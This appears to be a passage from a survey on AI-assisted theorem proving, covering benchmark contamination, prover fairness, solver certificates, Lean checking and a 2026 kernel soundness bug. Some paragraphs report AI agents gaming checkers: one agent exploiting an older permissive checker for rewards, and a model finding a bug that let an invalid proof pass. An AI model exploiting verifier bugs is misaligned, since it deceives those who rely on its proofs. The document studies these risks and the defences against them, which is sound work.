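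Specialised provers also struggle when the subject changes. Kimina-Prover-72B does very well on competition mathematics, but when *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) tested it on two collections of program verification tasks, it proved 7 of 32 theorems in one and 34 of 183 in the other. Agents based on Claude Code did best, and search provers did much worse, as one would expect from tools meant to fill small gaps.

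A model trained on one project can sometimes prove theorems from another. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion weights on proofs from seL4, a verified operating system kernel. It proved 51.7% of 660 seL4 theorems kept out of the training data, and 53.9% of 451 theorems from three Isabelle projects on cryptography. The model received relevant definitions and lemmas with each theorem. The cryptography theorems may be easier, so the model may still be less capable outside seL4 despite the similar percentages. LeanHammer's premise selector, which ranks facts by their text, also seemed to work about as well outside Mathlib as within it.

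Recent general-purpose agents handle project-specific definitions much better than the models in *TaoBench*. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on 100 tasks from 11 Lean projects, on subjects such as compilers and type systems. Without special proving tools, they solved 93 to 100 of the tasks, depending on the model and settings. Earlier systems had solved 65 to 94. These agents can search a project and revise their proofs, which the models in *TaoBench* could not do. The program running the model also made a large difference, as GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 tasks in Codex but only 67 in OpenCode, another coding program, at the same setting. The 100 tasks come from a collection of 500, and Lwin did not run the rest, which may be harder.

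### What the models may have seen before

These high scores are hard to interpret because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contain the test problems or their solutions. The model may then reproduce a memorized proof instead of finding one. Researchers who train a network for Vampire choose the training problems, so they can keep the test problems out, but hardly anyone outside the company that built a large language model knows everything it was trained on.

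Lwin's protocol removes existing proofs from the files an agent can read and restricts its internet access, so that the agent cannot look up an answer during the test. As Lwin points out, the protocol cannot show whether the model saw the answer in training.

Another approach is to ask for proofs that do not yet exist in the required form. VeriContest, a collection of 1,007 competition programs in Rust, appeared in May 2026 with proofs for the verifier Verus. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them, at a median cost of $1.20. The best model in the original evaluation, GPT-5.5, had produced a valid Verus proof for only 14% of the problems, but it had a single attempt and no chance to correct its errors.

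Opus could not have copied these Lean proofs, but it might have known the ideas in them. One program, for example, reverses the digits of a number, turning 123 into 321, with a loop that moves one digit at a time from the old number to the new one. The proof needs the invariant that moving the remaining digits in the same way will give the right answer. Opus wrote essentially the same invariant as the one in the Verus proof. The agent had no access to that proof during the test, but the proof had been public for months, so a recent model could have trained on it.

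Results from smaller models hint that better reasoning also played a part. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts. The newer Haiku 5.5 proved eight at its lowest effort setting and all ten at every higher one. If Haiku 5.5 had only been remembering proofs, more effort would probably have made less difference. This is weak evidence, though, because the sample is small and extra effort might also help a model adapt a proof it remembers.

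Release dates can sometimes rule out one kind of contamination. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that writes proofs in Minilang, a new proof language for Isabelle. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which came out four weeks before the large public collection of Minilang proofs appeared on 22 December 2025, so the model could not have trained on that collection. The agent still solved 72 of 73 competition problems, and all 73 with more time.

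This shows that a model can work in a proof language without training on thousands of examples. The agent made this easier by giving the model a structured list of possible steps, so it did not have to learn Minilang's exact notation. Minilang also passes small logical steps to search provers, which work the same way whether or not the model was trained on the language. Xu and colleagues caution that Minilang stays close to ordinary mathematical reasoning, so the result may not extend to less familiar formal languages. The competition problems were old, and the model's training data may well have included their solutions in English or in another proof assistant.

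Open conjectures avoid this difficulty, so the 147 that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved in *OEIS Open* are better evidence that a model can handle new problems than any score on a public collection of solved ones. But these conjectures concern sequences of whole numbers, which Mathlib covers well. Although they are a good test of whether a model can find a new proof, they provide little evidence that it can work with definitions it has never seen.

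## What can go wrong between a solver's answer and a true one

Whether a result is true depends on the prover's inferences, the translation into the prover's language, the program that checks the proof and the statement itself. A neural network that guides a prover and a language model that calls one can go wrong at different points. Memorising a proof may inflate a model's score, but the proof can still be correct.

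### A bad network can hide a proof but cannot invent one

A network that selects clauses cannot affect a prover's soundness, meaning that everything the prover proves follows from the assumptions. But it can make the prover incomplete by breaking the fairness rule, so that a useful clause is never selected.

Suppose a badly trained network gives a score of 1 to every irrelevant Q clause and 0 to every other clause. A prover that always selects the clause with the highest score then works through the endless Q clauses and never selects P(a) from the queue.

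The usual repair is to select the oldest clause at regular intervals, whatever its score. Here is the same bad network when every second selection goes by age:

| Round | Chosen by | Selected clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | score | Q(b) | none |
| 2 | age | P(a) | none |
| 3 | score | not Q(x) or Q(g(x)) | Q(g(b)) |
| 4 | age | not P(x) or P(f(x)) | P(f(a)) |
| 5 | score | Q(g(b)) | Q(g(g(b))) |
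| 6 | age | not P(f(f(a))) | none |
| 7 | score | Q(g(g(b))) | Q(g(g(g(b)))) |
| 8 | age | P(f(a)) | P(f(f(a))) |
| 9 | score | Q(g(g(g(b)))) | Q(g(g(g(g(b))))) |
| 10 | age | P(f(f(a))) | the empty clause |

The prover needs ten rounds instead of five, but it finds the proof. If only every tenth selection went by age, it would need 50 rounds. The repair works in general because new clauses join the queue behind older ones. If m older clauses are waiting, the prover reaches a given clause after at most m + 1 selections by age. The disadvantage is that the prover then uses the network for only some of its selections, even when the network is good.

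Fairness guarantees only that the prover will eventually process the clauses in its queue. If a hammer's premise selection leaves out the fact P(a), the prover receives only the rule for P and the negated conjecture. It can infer nothing from these two, so it soon runs out of clauses and correctly reports that the conjecture does not follow from what it received, even though the original theorem is true.

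A failed proof search is weak evidence against a conjecture. If the prover ran out of time, the result does not show whether a proof exists. If it ran out of clauses to process, the conjecture does not follow from the axioms, provided that the method is complete and nobody left out an assumption. An SMT solver may return "unknown" when its methods for general statements are incomplete. A language model is mistaken if it treats any of these results as a disproof, which requires a counterexample or a proof of the negation.

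### Certificates from SAT and SMT solvers

Any prover, with or without a neural network, can contain a bug that makes it wrongly report "proved". The remedy is a certificate, which lecture notes from MIT (2026) define as a short object that witnesses a claim and that a program can check efficiently.

When a SAT solver returns "sat", the certificate is the list of values it found. The checker puts them into the formula and confirms that every clause is true. For "unsat", a common certificate lists the clauses the solver learned, in order, and ends with the empty clause. The checker tests each learned clause by assuming it is false and following the consequences. If this leads to a conflict, the clause must be true.

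For example, to check the learned clause "x3 or not x8" from the first section, the checker sets x3 to false and x8 to true. The clause "not x8 or not x9" then makes x9 false, and "x9 or not x10" makes x10 false. But "x3 or not x8 or x10" requires x10 to be true, so there is a conflict and the checker accepts the learned clause. The checker never has to guess a value, which keeps the program simple, but a certificate for a hard formula can be very long.

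An SMT solver also has to justify its arithmetic steps. Suppose it reports that x > y, y > z and z > x cannot all hold. Its certificate can specify that the three inequalities should be added, which gives the contradiction x + y + z > x + y + z. The checker then does not have to work out which inequalities to combine.

A language model that acts on a bare "unsat" from Z3 relies on all the code in Z3 that produced the answer. With a certificate, it relies only on the much smaller program that checks the certificate. Either way, the result applies only to the formulas that the solver received, so checking a certificate can't reveal an error in translating a puzzle from English.

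A proof assistant can check a certificate too, but this may be slow. Lean's tactic *bv_decide*, which uses a SAT solver for problems about machine arithmetic, has run part of the check as compiled code to save time. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. An earlier version of the page described this as generally trustworthy for a tactic like *bv_decide*, but warned that outside checkers could not recheck such proofs.

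### From a Lean goal to a checked proof

A hammer call passes through more programs than a direct call to a solver, but the kernel catches most of their mistakes:

| Stage | Possible error | Result when the kernel checks the proof | Result when the system trusts the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | It differs from what the author meant | Lean accepts the wrong theorem | The system accepts the wrong theorem |
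| Translation | It changes the meaning | The call fails | The system may accept a false theorem |
| Search | The prover makes an invalid step | The call fails | The system may accept a false theorem |
| Reconstruction | Lean cannot rebuild a valid proof | The call fails | This stage is absent |
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid proof | Lean may accept a false theorem | This stage is absent |

One translation error arises when a type has no members. The claim "if everyone in the room is asleep, then someone in the room is asleep" is false when the room is empty, because its first half is then automatically true and its second half is false. Lean allows empty types, but in the standard input language for provers such as Vampire, every type has at least one member. Vampire can therefore find a valid proof of the translated claim even though the original is false in Lean.

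Bodingbauer and Kovács designed Vampire-Hammer to deal with this. It first searches briefly for a member of the type. If it finds none, it still runs Vampire but records the assumption that the type has a member. A proof that does not use the assumption can go straight to reconstruction. If the proof does use it, Vampire-Hammer tries to prove the goal separately for an empty type, then combines the two cases. It would correctly fail to prove the claim about sleepers.

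Reconstruction can also fail on a correct proof. Vampire treats a clause as an unordered set and may rearrange its parts without recording the change, but the order matters in Lean's version of the step. Bodingbauer and Kovács therefore had Vampire record each rearrangement. If other details are missing or Vampire uses an unexpected rule, Vampire-Hammer tries to prove the step with Lean's *grind* tactic. If *grind* also fails, the user loses a valid proof but does not get a false theorem.

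### What "checked in Lean" establishes

The kernel cannot detect a wrong statement, and a language model can produce proofs much faster than people can review what they state. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the Xena Project blog, discusses this in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions about a collection of Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

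1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, since a false statement can be well formed.

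This slip is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the result. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally assumed both n ≥ 3 and n < 3, no number would meet the conditions, and a model could prove the theorem in one line.

Some statements are also too long to check quickly. In October 2026 the company Axiom published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the 26 "sporadic" groups. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because a mistake in a definition would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove.

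Lean code sometimes proves a different result from the paper's. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to expect the rest of the code to fail his tests, but nobody had yet applied them systematically.

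A Lean proof may not confirm the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a model translating a proof into Lean can change the argument to make it compile. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem if the formal statement is faithful, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written argument has to check it separately.

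Compiling the code can be difficult too. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling it. He made no claims about the proof until it compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean offers increasingly strict ways to check a proof. The check marks beside a theorem in the editor are enough for everyday work, but they can appear even if the proof uses an earlier theorem whose own proof has a gap. A command that lists the proof's axioms reveals such gaps. The Lean Language Reference counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a stricter tool called comparator.

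With comparator, a person writes the intended statement in a separate file. The tool compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and sends the result to the kernel. According to its Reservoir page, comparator then guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. It does not check that the statement in the separate file expresses what the person meant.

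This caution has some basis. In a 2025 Zulip Chat Archive discussion, Jason Rute said that a DeepSeek model seemed to have found a bug that let an invalid proof pass the editor, the compiler and a basic rechecking tool. According to *Agent Hunt* (2026), researchers on the Megalodon project took a precaution similar to comparator's by fixing 230 definitions and 393 main theorems in advance, so that the agents could not earn rewards by changing them. Even so, Kaliszyk reports that one agent exploited an older, more permissive checker.

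These cases do not show that models commonly cheat when they write proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Training that rewards every accepted proof could also lead a model to find a bug by accident.

### A false proof that Lean's kernel accepted

Buzzard's fourth question became urgent in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. The disproof had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was invalid.

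Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The bug involved nested inductive types, such as a tree type in which each tree contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a type into a simpler one before checking it. In certain cases, this conversion dropped part of the original definition, so the kernel never checked that part. A proof could contain an error there and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

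The bug was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the error. An attacker needed a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura opposes banning such programs, because the kernel has to reject bad proofs whatever their source.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the bug also got past comparator, the strictest of the recommended checks.

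The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean. Nanoda did not share the bug, but the version used was a week out of date, and the disproof exploited a different bug that developers had already fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two separate bugs, but only if people keep both checkers up to date.

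Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is more sceptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He thinks a smaller kernel is better protection. Isabelle's code for deriving recursive data types from a few basic principles is outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code cannot lead to a false theorem.

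De Moura partly answered Paulson in a postmortem published two days later. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These were deliberate tests, so Paulson could still say that no checker had caught an error in ordinary use. But they show that an independently written second kernel can protect against mistakes in the first. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the July bug because its code for inductive types closely follows the official kernel's.

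A more thorough solution is to prove that a checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that an attempt to do this exposed a soundness bug in Lean. As of July 2026, that proof did not yet cover inductive types. In October, Lean began to include con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. A contradiction has none, so con-leche should never accept one if set theory is consistent. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When Levent Alpöge published the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

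Bugs in the compiler or in the code that runs the checker could still cause errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in one of Lean's text functions, outside the kernel, that made Lean show its usual check marks beside a nonsensical proof. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used a tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking procedure. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions. Lean users can now use a single command to run both versions along with nanoda and lean4lean. None of these checkers can check whether the theorem is the one the user meant.

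### What a person can inspect

In a guided prover, a person can see every clause's score and the order in which the prover selected the clauses. This can reveal which useful clause the network ranked badly, but not why. The finished proof is easier to check because it lists each clause with its parent clauses and the rule that produced it. But the proof can be hard to follow, as ENIGMA's 359-step proof is, and it has no outline in terms a person would use.

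When a language model calls a prover, a log can record each request and its result. A person can compare the formulas in the requests with the original question and may notice that the model mistranslated an "or". The log does not show how the prover reached its answer unless the log includes a certificate or a proof.

A hammer can also leave the most interesting part out of a written proof. Vampire-Hammer's proof of the theorem about groups contains only the word "vampire". It is shorter than the explicit proof and just as reliable, but a reader would not learn the trick with the three squares from it.

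Proofs that a model writes in full are not necessarily more readable. In an experiment with Mizar, Kaliszyk removed the proofs from an article and had AI write new ones, which were about twice as long as the human originals. He lists "ugly" formal proofs among the remaining problems.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) regard unreadable proofs as a threat to mathematics. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that OpenAI's 722 papers far exceed the attention available for this. Because a kernel removes much of the need to check each step by hand, their argument is less convincing as a reason to doubt formally checked theorems than as a concern about whether proofs explain why a theorem is true or supply ideas for other problems.

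A hammer can help with this if the model uses it only for routine gaps. In the proof that √2 is irrational, for example, Sledgehammer supplies details that most readers would skip.
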